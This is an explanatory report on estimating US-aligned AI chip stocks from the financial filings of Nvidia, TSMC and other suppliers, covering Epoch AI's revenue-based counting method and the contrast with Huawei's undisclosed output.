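# How company financial reports reveal US-aligned AI computing power, and what stays hidden in China and in government

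## AI chips, company reports and the claim of one-sided openness

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the huge number of simple multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Most AI chips outside China come from publicly traded companies, which must publish their revenue, so analysts estimate how many AI chips exist largely by working backwards from financial reports. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, is not publicly traded and publishes no chip counts. This contrast led to the claim that American computing power is visible to China while Chinese computing power is hidden from the United States.

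The count of AI chips matters because an agreement to limit AI would probably have to rely on tracking them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that each side first locate the other's AI chips, then check that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run. Chips missed in the first count can be used for such a run without adding to the unexplained chip-hours.

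### From the designer to the data center

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the most widely used AI chips. It calls them graphics processing units (GPUs) because they were first used for video games. A GPU has thousands of small computing cores that work in parallel, which suits both graphics and AI.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. The company's *Annual Review* (2026), which includes its annual report to the US regulator, names its main suppliers. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs, produces the silicon; the largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. SK Hynix of South Korea supplies memory. Hon Hai of Taiwan, also known as Foxconn, assembles finished products, including complete AI servers. Cloud companies such as Microsoft buy the servers, install them in data centers and rent out access to them. AI developers such as Anthropic are at the end of the chain,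 and many of them rent most of the chips they use.

Some cloud companies also commission their own chips, called custom accelerators, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Google pays Broadcom to help get TPUs made, so even a chip that Google designs for itself shows up as revenue in another listed company's accounts.

Huawei's chips are harder to trace through company accounts than American ones. Nvidia lists Huawei in four of its five groups of competitors, including those for AI chips, cloud services and networking equipment. On the American side, a chip usually passes between listed companies, and each transfer appears as a sale in one company's accounts and a purchase in another's. When Huawei's cloud business takes chips from Huawei's own designers, the transfer stays inside one unlisted company. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that manufactures for Huawei, is listed, so part of the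 chain is visible.

### Stock, sales and a common unit

A quarterly report covers sales in one quarter. An agreement would need a figure for the compute stock, which is the total processing power of all existing AI chips, or of those one party holds, on a given date. In principle, the stock equals all past sales minus the chips that have worn out or been scrapped.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from a research organization that measures trends in AI, does not explicitly subtract scrapped chips, on the grounds that growth has been so fast that old chips hardly matter. Arithmetic supports this. If the computing power sold each year is *g* times that of the year before, the last *n* years account for a share of 1 − 1/*g*ⁿ of everything ever sold. With yearly doubling, the last two years make up three quarters of the total and the last three years seven eighths. An error in last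 year's sales therefore distorts a stock estimate much more than a similar percentage error in sales from five years ago. Older sales would matter more if growth slowed.

Chips also differ widely in speed, which makes a plain count of them misleading. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any AI chip's processing speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI computes it as follows:

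H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" is a compact, low-precision number format that AI developers now commonly use. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. A company with a million of each would have two million chips and 3.3 million H100e.

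The unit relies on chips' specifications on paper, and two chips with the same rating can do quite different amounts of useful work, for instance because one has faster memory. Using another number format would also give somewhat different ratios, though Epoch AI thinks the choice seldom matters much, since a chip's speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter.

### Owner, user, place and operation

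Suppose Microsoft buys a chip, installs it in a Swedish data center that is still waiting for its power connection, and rents it to a developer in San Francisco. An analyst could reasonably classify the chip by its owner, its user, its location or whether it is running, and much confusion about compute comes from mixing these classifications.

*US-aligned compute* means the AI chips owned by companies or governments of the United States and its allies, wherever the chips are located. If an American cloud company installs chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, those chips are US-aligned, while chips that a Chinese company owns in the same building are not. A limit on chip ownership would therefore leave out much of the computing power that each side can use.

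Chip use is harder to see than chip ownership because the big developers rent from the big cloud companies. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets on chip sales, owners, users and data centers, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that the compute a developer uses is distinct from the compute it owns.

Company accounts report revenue by geography, which is easy to mistake for the location of the chips. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the fiscal year that ended on January 25, 2026, sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan account for $42.3 billion, about a fifth of all revenue, but many of them are presumably server makers that resell the chips. Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted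 for 76% of the data-center revenue from Taiwan-based buyers. The $19.7 billion from customers with headquarters in China and Hong Kong likewise doesn't show how many chips are in China.

Sales revenue doesn't show whether a chip is running, because Nvidia records revenue when it sells the chip, not when the buyer switches it on. Epoch AI tries to count chips that suppliers have delivered ready for installation, and notes that bringing them online can take more time.

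### What a listed company must publish

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires US public companies to file an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the other three quarters. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for example, covers the quarter to April 26. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts, and the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify each report. Nvidia signed its latest 10-K on February 25, 2026, one month after its fiscal year ended. Anyone can download these filings for free, but US law lets companies leave out classified information.

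A company must report its results by business segment, divided the way its chief executive reviews the business. Nvidia has two segments: Compute & Networking, with $193.5 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026, and Graphics, with $22.5 billion. Neither matches its AI chip sales. Compute & Networking includes switches, cables and products for cars, yet its revenue is slightly less than the $193.7 billion that Nvidia reports for its data-center market in the same note, so some data-center revenue must be in the Graphics segment.

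US accounting rules also require a company to disclose when a customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but let it withhold the customer's name. Nvidia reports that one direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue in fiscal 2026, roughly $47 billion, and another for 14%. In the quarterly filing that Fortune (2025) examined, the two largest buyers appear only as "Customer A", with 23% of the quarter's revenue, and "Customer B", with 16%. These figures show how concentrated the sales are, but even the names might not settle who owns the chips, because a direct customer can be a cloud company or a distributor or server maker buying on behalf of one.

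Companies have wide freedom in how they break revenue down further. Until early 2026, Nvidia split its data-center revenue into compute and networking, which helps in counting AI chips because network switches are not AI chips. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, it began splitting the revenue by customer instead, separating the largest cloud and consumer internet companies (*hyperscalers*) from all other data-center buyers. It also restated earlier periods to match. For that one quarter, Nvidia still gave the old figures, $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. An analyst who treated all data-center revenue as chip revenue would have overstated chip revenue by about 25%.

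### What companies volunteer

Much of the most useful information comes from outside the compulsory forms. With each quarter's results, Nvidia issues a press release and a written commentary by its chief financial officer, and holds a conference call. Anyone can listen to the call live, but only financial analysts and institutional investors can ask questions (Nvidia, 2025). Executives sometimes give details that are not in the accounts. After the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, put the revenue from Rubin, its newest generation of chips, at nearly $20 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Nvidia's segment figures do not break out revenue by chip generation.

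The most valuable voluntary statements are unit disclosures, in which a company says how many chips it has made, sold or installed, but these are rare. Epoch AI finds that chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales, and that Nvidia has made the most informative statements, about its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia is not obliged to repeat or update those statements.

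Voluntary statements also carry less legal weight. In a November 2025 notice to the SEC, Nvidia (2025) said it was "furnishing" its press release and commentary, not "filing" them, which keeps them outside the special liability that US law attaches to false statements in filed documents. The general ban on securities fraud still covers them, so an executive who invented a chip count would be taking a serious risk, and a vague or oddly defined count is a more realistic worry.

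### Foreign companies, and a possible change

*SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies Through New Form 10-S* (Hoang, Doerksen and colleagues, 2026) describes the compulsory Form 10-Q as a regime for US domestic companies. TSMC is a foreign issuer, with its main listing in Taipei and certificates representing its shares traded in New York. It must file an annual report with the SEC on Form 20-F, but no Form 10-Q. Between annual reports, it uses Form 6-K to give the SEC what it publishes in Taiwan. Readers of TSMC's reports lose nothing by this, because Taiwan requires quarterly accounts and monthly revenue figures, and no American chip company has to report that often.

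The American rules may loosen. In May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to let public companies file one half-yearly report in place of their quarterly ones. In a late-November review, *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman still lists this as a proposal and expects final rules on the SEC's more advanced projects in early 2027. Many companies might keep publishing quarterly figures because investors want them, but they would no longer have to. The SEC designed these reporting requirements for shareholders, and it can change them for shareholders' sake without considering the effect on people who use the reports to count chips.

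### The claim in its strongest form

A reader in Beijing can estimate the American compute stock from free documents, while a reader in Washington has no such documents for Huawei.

The claim of one-sided openness has considerable support. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) carried the figure within a day on the English site of China's state news agency. Fortune puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI GPUs above 90%, so one company's accounts cover most of that market. Epoch AI tracks five chip designers that together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, and all but Huawei have shares listed in the United States. Because the American supply chain includes so many listed companies, an analyst can check a seller's revenue against its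 suppliers' sales and its customers' spending.

Huawei's annual report gives revenue for broad lines of business but not for AI chips, and Huawei has no duty to investors on any stock exchange to disclose that figure. A reader in Washington therefore can't estimate how many AI chips Huawei sold by dividing its chip revenue by a price.

Even so, the claim of one-sided openness is narrower than it sounds. American companies don't have to publish chip counts, and Beijing mostly gets dollar figures from their reports, so a lot depends on how accurately chip counts can be estimated from those figures. Some Chinese chip companies other than Huawei are listed and report to their own exchanges. The claim also leaves out chips owned by either government, and it covers only public documents. Washington may know a fair amount about Huawei by other means, in which case the two governments' knowledge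 of each other is less lopsided than those documents suggest.

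## From Nvidia's revenue to a count of its chips

Epoch AI publishes the reasoning and code behind its revenue-based estimate of Nvidia's chip sales, so an outsider can check each step. For each quarter and each type of chip, the calculation is:

chips sold = compute revenue × that chip's share of the revenue ÷ average selling price

Adding up the results gives the number of chips sold to date. Only the compute revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI infers the shares mainly from executives' remarks, and the prices from press reports and analysts' estimates. It counts the flagship data-center GPUs sold since 2022 and leaves out gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. It uses other methods for custom accelerators.

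### Finding the compute revenue

The calculation starts with Nvidia's data-center revenue, which was $115.2 billion in fiscal 2025, the year that ended on January 26, 2025. Networking equipment accounted for $13.0 billion of that and compute for the other $102.2 billion. Networking's share of data-center revenue changes a lot from year to year. It was 18% in fiscal 2024, 11% in fiscal 2025 and 16% in fiscal 2026, according to Nvidia's annual figures.

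Nvidia's compute revenue includes AI software and its cloud rental business as well as hardware. Epoch AI estimates that software and cloud rental brought in about $2 billion in 2024, and it treats 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware sales.

Nvidia's fiscal year runs about 11 months ahead of the calendar year, so Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's chips over the calendar quarters it overlaps. Fiscal quarters also differ in length, and the one ending in January 2027 will have 14 weeks instead of 13. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's revenue forecast for that quarter at about $130 billion, which is 12% more than the previous quarter's revenue but only about 4% more per week.

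### Splitting it by generation

Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about every two years, and each costs more than the last. The A100 was the flagship until late 2022. The Hopper generation (the H100 and the larger-memory H200) dominated 2023 and 2024, and Blackwell took over in 2025. Epoch AI uses remarks to investors to estimate each generation's share of revenue.

These remarks vary in precision. Nvidia put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025 and said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-center compute revenue in the next quarter. But it described H100 revenue in January 2023 only as "much higher than A100", which an analyst has to turn into a percentage.

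For a time Nvidia also sold weaker chips in China that complied with US export rules, including the H800 and later the H20. Epoch AI estimates their share largely from China's share of Nvidia's sales, which gives about 13% for the H20 from February 2024 to April 2025. It sets the share of the L40, a lower-grade data-center chip, to zero because little information exists about its sales, so any L40 revenue is counted in the Hopper total.

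### Estimating the price

Nvidia does not publish prices for its current flagship chips, so Epoch AI estimates their average selling price, which is what Nvidia receives per chip after discounts. Epoch AI sets a low and a high price for each chip, based on figures from news reports, analysts and company remarks.

| Chip | Period | Epoch AI's price range per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
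| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| Blackwell, in GB200 systems | from late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| Blackwell, in GB300 systems | from mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Estimating the count is difficult in large part because Nvidia sells some GPUs on their own and others inside complete servers. According to one breakdown that Epoch AI uses, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the GPUs alone. If Nvidia sold every GPU this way, dividing its revenue by the bare GPU price would badly overstate the count. However, companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. A 2023 article put Nvidia's own H100 servers at about 20% of its data-center revenue. If that's right, the other server parts made up less than 10%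 of that revenue. Epoch AI doesn't model the server market in detail, but widens its price ranges to allow for server sales.

Blackwell makes this harder because customers mostly buy it as a rack of 72 GPUs. The bank HSBC estimated the price of a GB200 rack at $2.6 million, and the research firm SemiAnalysis at $3.2 million to $3.5 million. Together, these estimates imply $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but some of that money counts as networking revenue and some goes to the companies that build the racks. Epoch AI also estimated the price from the manufacturing cost. It estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so a gross margin of 75% to 80% implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000. It considers this less reliable than the rack prices because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on that chip.

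### One year worked through

Fiscal 2025 is a convenient example because Nvidia sold three kinds of AI chip in large numbers that year. The arithmetic here is simpler than Epoch AI's quarter-by-quarter model but uses the same assumptions.

If 97.5% of Nvidia's compute revenue comes from hardware, hardware revenue is $99.6 billion. The H20 accounts for 13% of that, or $12.9 billion, and Blackwell for $11 billion. The remaining $75.7 billion is from Hopper.

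| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.7 billion | $25,000–32,000 | 2.4–3.0 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $10,000–15,000 | 0.9–1.3 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 0.26–0.33 million |

Epoch AI bases its single best guess on the geometric mean of the low and high prices, which is the square root of their product. For Hopper in 2024 this is about $28,200, giving 2.7 million chips. The geometric mean suits this calculation because dividing revenue by it gives a count that is above the low estimate by the same factor as it is below the high one.

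The calculation gives about 1.06 million H20s at the middle price. By comparison, Reuters reported that analysts thought Nvidia had shipped about 1 million in 2024 for more than $12 billion.

The price ranges alone make each count uncertain by about 13% to 22% in either direction. Adding up several years would shrink this percentage error if the yearly errors were independent, but they probably aren't. Several of the price estimates come from the same few analysts, and a misjudged server premium would shift every year's count in the same direction. The error in the audited revenue is negligible by comparison.

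### The Hopper check

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion through October 2025, excluding sales to China. These figures, which work out to an average of $25,000 per GPU, gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method of estimating chip counts from revenue.

Epoch AI's allocation gives Hopper about $126 billion of compute revenue, which doesn't fit both of Huang's figures:

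- At $30,000 per chip, $126 billion buys 4.2 million chips, close to Huang's count but at a higher price.
- At $25,000 per chip, it buys 5 million chips, which matches his price but is a quarter above his count.

Huang's figures are round, so they imply only a rough average price. If "4 million" could mean 3.5 to 4.5 million and "$100 billion" could mean $95 billion to $105 billion, the average price could be anywhere from about $21,000 to $30,000. Rounding explains the revenue gap less easily, because $126 billion is far from $100 billion, though Epoch AI thinks it could.

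Epoch AI offers several other explanations for the gap. Its Hopper revenue figure may include server parts, although Huang's total arguably should include them too. Some of the revenue may have come from the L40, but filling the gap would take close to $20 billion of L40 sales, and one analyst had forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. Software revenue may have been higher than assumed, or some of the revenue may belong to the A100 or Blackwell.

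Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, within 8% of Huang's figure. This match is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because Epoch AI raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's statement. Using the reported late-2024 H100 prices of $20,000 to $25,000 would have produced a higher count.

### The Blackwell check

The model is less accurate for Blackwell. It estimates 2.54 million GPUs through October 2025, made up of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 of the newer B300s. Huang's figure was 3 million, so the estimate is about 15% too low.

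Huang actually said 6 million. Each Blackwell package contains two silicon dies, and he counted each die as a GPU. The 2.54 million packages would be about 5 million dies, so rounding doesn't explain the gap. The wording would also matter in any agreement that limited the number of chips, because two governments could accept the same Nvidia statement and still disagree by a factor of two about how many chips it covered.

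Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high, partly because it prices every chip as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, while standalone versions are cheaper. At the midpoints of its price ranges, the modeled chips correspond to about $100 billion of revenue. Dividing that by 3 million chips gives about $33,000 each, which is at the bottom of the GB200 range and below the GB300 range. Prices alone could therefore explain the gap only if Epoch AI had overestimated most of them.

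The other possibility is that the model assigns too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. At the model's average price, 3 million Blackwells would bring in about $118 billion, or $18 billion more than the model assigns to them. Moving that $18 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would leave Hopper with $108 billion, or $27,000 for each of Huang's 4 million chips. The model would then be close to both of Huang's statements. Epoch AI considers this explanation possible but notes that Nvidia's remarks on the split in 2025 were fairly specific, and it leaves the difference unresolved.

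The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million in the model and 7 million according to Huang. They cancel less well in computing power, because a Blackwell is much faster than a Hopper. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e and every Hopper as one, the model gives about 10.7 million H100e and Huang's figures give 11.5 million, so the model is about 7% too low. That is a small error for a stock estimate, but people outside Nvidia know that the model undercounts Blackwell only because one executive made both statements voluntarily.

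### How definitions move the geography

Estimating US-aligned compute also requires knowing who bought the chips. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia changed how it sorts revenue by country, which shifted billions of dollars of reported revenue between countries even though the sales were the same.

Nvidia's China revenue in fiscal 2025 was $17.1 billion under the old method, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a compilation of company data. In its fiscal 2026 annual report, Nvidia restated the same year by the location of customers' headquarters, which raised the figure to $25.0 billion.

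| Fiscal 2025 revenue | Old method | By customers' headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | included in the rest |
| Rest of the world | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Singapore accounts for most of the change. In the new figures, only $4.4 billion of revenue comes from outside the United States, Taiwan and China. At least $19.3 billion of the old Singapore revenue must therefore have come from companies headquartered in those three places. Presumably these companies had Nvidia bill offices in Singapore.

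China's share of revenue rises from 13% to 19% under the new method. This affects the chip count because Epoch AI uses China's share to estimate H20 sales. Using 19% in the fiscal 2025 example would give about 1.6 million H20s instead of 1.06 million. The lower share seems closer for this purpose, since the outside estimate is about 1 million. The 19% covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming cards, and a Chinese company may install chips abroad or resell them.

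Headquarters are a better guide than billing addresses for counting chips by owner, but Nvidia uses the headquarters of the direct customer, who often isn't the final owner.

Taiwan is the clearest case because it has many server makers. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from Taiwan-based customers came from American and European end customers. It gives this figure for fiscal 2026 only, and outsiders can't check it.

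Nvidia also doesn't say how much of the $42.3 billion from Taiwan was data-center revenue. If all of it was, $32.2 billion came from American and European end customers and $10.2 billion from end customers elsewhere, who could be in Taiwan itself, Japan, the Gulf states or China. At GB200 prices, $10.2 billion would buy roughly 240,000 to 310,000 GPUs.

Nvidia's China revenue is just as easy to misread. Customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, but Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-center products to China in that quarter and had earned nothing under the new US licenses to sell H200s there. The $4.6 billion must have come from other products, such as gaming cards, or from goods these customers received elsewhere. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's later forecasts assume no data-center compute revenue from China.

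### The new categories of fiscal 2027

Nvidia now splits its data-center revenue by customer into hyperscalers and a group it calls "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" (ACIE). All other revenue falls under "Edge Computing", which includes PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars.

The latest results, for the quarter to October 25, 2026, use these categories:

| Quarter to October 2026 | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
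|---|---|---|
| Data center | $107.6 billion | +110% |
| of which hyperscale | $60.1 billion | +71% |
| of which ACIE | $47.5 billion | +195% |
| Edge computing | $8.2 billion | +42% |

Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) adds up four older categories for earlier quarters to keep its series consistent with Nvidia's new combined figure. The four categories cannot be continued into later quarters, because nobody can split the combined figure.

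The loss of separate compute and networking revenue figures does more damage to a chip count. Nvidia's Form 10-Q for the quarter to April 2026 doesn't separate the two, and its press release for the following quarter gives data-center revenue as a single figure of $89.0 billion (Nvidia, 2026). The Compute & Networking segment, which had $106 billion of revenue in the October quarter, also combines them. Nvidia can still publish the split voluntarily, as it did for the April quarter, but analysts can no longer rely on getting it.

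Without the split between compute and networking revenue, an analyst has to guess networking's share. In the October quarter, a share of 11%, as in fiscal 2025, would leave $95.8 billion for compute, while a share of 20%, about the level of the April quarter, would leave $86.1 billion. At $40,000 per chip, the difference is about 240,000 chips. In percentage terms, this error is smaller than the uncertainty about prices, as long as networking's share stays within its past range. If networking revenue keeps growing faster than compute revenue, an analyst who holds the share fixed will overcount chips by more each quarter.

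Compute revenue is also becoming a poorer guide to the number of GPUs. Nvidia now sells its Vera CPU (a general-purpose processor) on its own, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. It also has the Groq 3 LPX, a separate accelerator for running AI models, in full production. Agreements worth $32 billion with smaller cloud companies let Nvidia take part of their rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum, on top of what it earns from selling them hardware. Dividing all of this revenue by the price of a GPU would overstate the number of GPUs sold.

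The chip count for Rubin, the newest generation, depends heavily on the assumed price. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the October quarter, which would be 400,000 GPUs at an illustrative $50,000 each, or 250,000 at $80,000. Some of that revenue may have come from CPUs and networking equipment, because Nvidia gave the figure for the whole Rubin platform. Analysts eventually had years of reported prices and a unit count from Huang to check their estimates for Hopper and Blackwell, but they have neither for a generation in its first quarter of production shipments.

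### What unnamed customers and resellers conceal

Nvidia's sales have become more concentrated among a few direct customers. In fiscal 2024, one customer reached the 10% disclosure threshold, accounting for 13% of revenue. In fiscal 2025, three did, accounting for 12%, 11% and 11%. In the quarter to April 2026, three customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16%, or about $44 billion in total.

All three unnamed customers must have their headquarters in the United States. The smallest spent about $13 billion, while all customers based in Taiwan together spent $12.0 billion, and those in China and the rest of the world spent even less.

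A direct customer of Nvidia could be a server maker buying for someone else. Nvidia calls the end buyers indirect customers. It estimates the revenue from them using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data, and says that some account for 10% or more of its revenue. It doesn't publish their names or individual shares.

Some of the largest users rent computing power from cloud companies and don't buy chips even indirectly. Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by purchasing cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Resellers also make chips hard to trace after the first sale, which is one reason Nvidia's figures can't show how many chips smugglers take to China.

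Nvidia's revisions occasionally reveal information it didn't set out to publish. In the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia moved one unnamed company from ACIE to hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and restated earlier quarters to match. The restatement raised hyperscale revenue for the April quarter from $37.9 billion to $43.1 billion and lowered ACIE revenue by the same $5.2 billion. If nothing else changed, that company spent $5.2 billion with Nvidia in the April quarter.

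Repeating the subtraction for the nine quarters from early 2024 to April 2026 shows that the company spent about $29.5 billion in total. Its quarterly spending ranged from $0.2 billion in the first quarter to $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026. This unevenness suggests that the company buys in large batches. Anyone who knows when the big AI developers opened their data centers could try to identify the company by comparing those dates with its spending.

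The revision also shows that conclusions based on the new categories can be fragile. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports sales of graphics solutions as a separate segment* noted that ACIE revenue had almost caught up with hyperscale revenue, which was correct on the figures at the time. Three months later, the restated figures put ACIE 25% below hyperscale for the same quarter and lowered hyperscale's revenue growth over the year to April 2026 from 115% to 93%.

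### Supply commitments as a view of next year

Nvidia's revenue reflects chips it has already sold, while its supply commitments give some idea of what it will sell. These commitments are the amounts it has agreed to pay suppliers for manufacturing, components and future capacity. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia expects to pay $69 billion of the October total by the end of fiscal 2027 in January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion after that.

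Nvidia's purchase commitments more than tripled in six months, but its planned chip production surely did not grow as much. Nvidia attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear memory contracts, which add future years' purchases to the current total. Some of the agreements also let Nvidia cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order.

If Nvidia meets its forecast for the current quarter, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion. It expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring it to about $740 billion. Nvidia also expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% that year, which implies costs of $200 billion to $208 billion. Its $203 billion of purchase commitments for fiscal 2028 falls inside that range. The match is probably partly a coincidence, since Nvidia's costs include more than these purchases, and some parts it buys that year will go into products it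 sells later. Still, it suggests that Nvidia has already arranged much of the supply its forecast requires.

A reader in Beijing can therefore roughly estimate Nvidia's output more than a year ahead, but only in dollars. Converting those dollars into chips will require a new price estimate. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honor existing orders, but it plans to change its prices in fiscal 2028 and has not said by how much or for which products. If prices rise by 10% and an analyst keeps using the old ones, the chip count will be 10% too high.

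## What TSMC, Broadcom and other suppliers report

Nvidia pays TSMC to manufacture its GPUs, and TSMC reports that money as revenue. Analysts can therefore compare chip sales estimates based on Nvidia's revenue with TSMC's accounts. TSMC also makes chips for Apple, AMD and Broadcom. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), a market analyst says every leading AI chip "still runs through" TSMC's factories. That is roughly right for US-aligned chips, but Huawei relies on SMIC.

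### What TSMC publishes, and when

TSMC announces its revenue every month, about ten days after the month ends. TSMC (2026) reported August revenue of 514.81 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$), up 10.1% from July and 53.3% from a year earlier, but gave no breakdown by product or customer. The monthly figures are unaudited (TSMC, *2026 Monthly Revenue*, 2026).

TSMC's monthly revenue figures still let readers calculate the quarterly total before the company reports it. On October 8, TSMC announced September revenue of NT$511.86 billion, and Reuters calculated third-quarter revenue of NT$1.49 trillion from the monthly figures, as The Standard's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026) reported. TSMC published its quarterly results a week later. The August announcement implies July revenue of about NT$467.6 billion, so the three months add up to NT$1,494.3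 billion, compared with the NT$1,494.24 billion TSMC reported.

TSMC's quarterly results also break down its revenue in two ways. They divide revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes chips, by manufacturing process, with labels such as "3-nanometer" for each generation of technology. They divide total revenue, which also includes packaging and testing, by type of product. The largest type is high-performance computing, which brought in 61% of the $35.9 billion in revenue reported in *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter, its share had risen to 68% of $46.7 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

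| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| High-performance computing, share of total | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| High-performance computing, in dollars | $21.9 billion | $26.5 billion | $31.8 billion |
| Smartphones, share of total | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| 2-nanometer, share of wafer revenue | none listed | 3% | 8% |
| 3-nanometer | 25% | 30% | 33% |
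| 5-nanometer | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7-nanometer | 13% | 11% | 10% |

The process shares for the third quarter are from Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026).

TSMC doesn't name its large customers. On its July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), an analyst thought that the five biggest were becoming a larger part of its business than ever before. C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, said this did not worry him and that there were many new players in AI, without naming any.

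TSMC also forecasts its growth. In January it expected 2026 revenue to rise by close to 30% in US dollars. It raised this to above 30% in April and slightly above 40% in July. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports a further increase to about 44% in October. A projection of the year's chip output based on the January forecast would have started from a revenue figure about 10% too low.

### Why the high-performance share is not an AI share

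TSMC's 2024 annual report defines high-performance computing broadly, to include PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and mobile base stations. The products it lists under this heading include AI accelerators, PC processors, gaming GPUs, server processors and networking chips.

Counting all of TSMC's high-performance computing revenue as AI chip revenue would probably overstate AI chip revenue more than threefold. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at $122 billion, 58% of it from high-performance computing, which is about $71 billion. Wei said on the same call that AI accelerators accounted for a "high-teens percent" of total revenue. If that means 17% to 19%, accelerators brought in $21 billion to $23 billion.

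The breakdown by process doesn't isolate AI chips either. Heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains that TSMC counts Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators as 5-nanometer products because it includes the improved 4-nanometer versions of that process in the same category. The 3-nanometer line mixes AI chips with phone chips for companies such as Apple and MediaTek. TSMC is also converting some 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production, so the fall in the 5-nanometer share this year doesn't mean it is making fewer AI chips.

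### What the "AI accelerator" figure adds

The accelerator share is TSMC's most useful number for estimating chip counts. The 2024 annual report describes accelerators as including AI GPUs and custom AI chips, and lists server processors and networking chips separately. The share therefore combines chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and excludes chips for PCs and game consoles.

It is also vague. Wei gave it on a conference call, as a range in words for a whole year. TSMC has forecast that accelerator revenue will grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, but in July Wei would say only that growth was now stronger. He was also asked whether accelerators include the CPUs that AI agents increasingly need, and he didn't answer. His prepared remarks treat CPUs as additional to accelerators.

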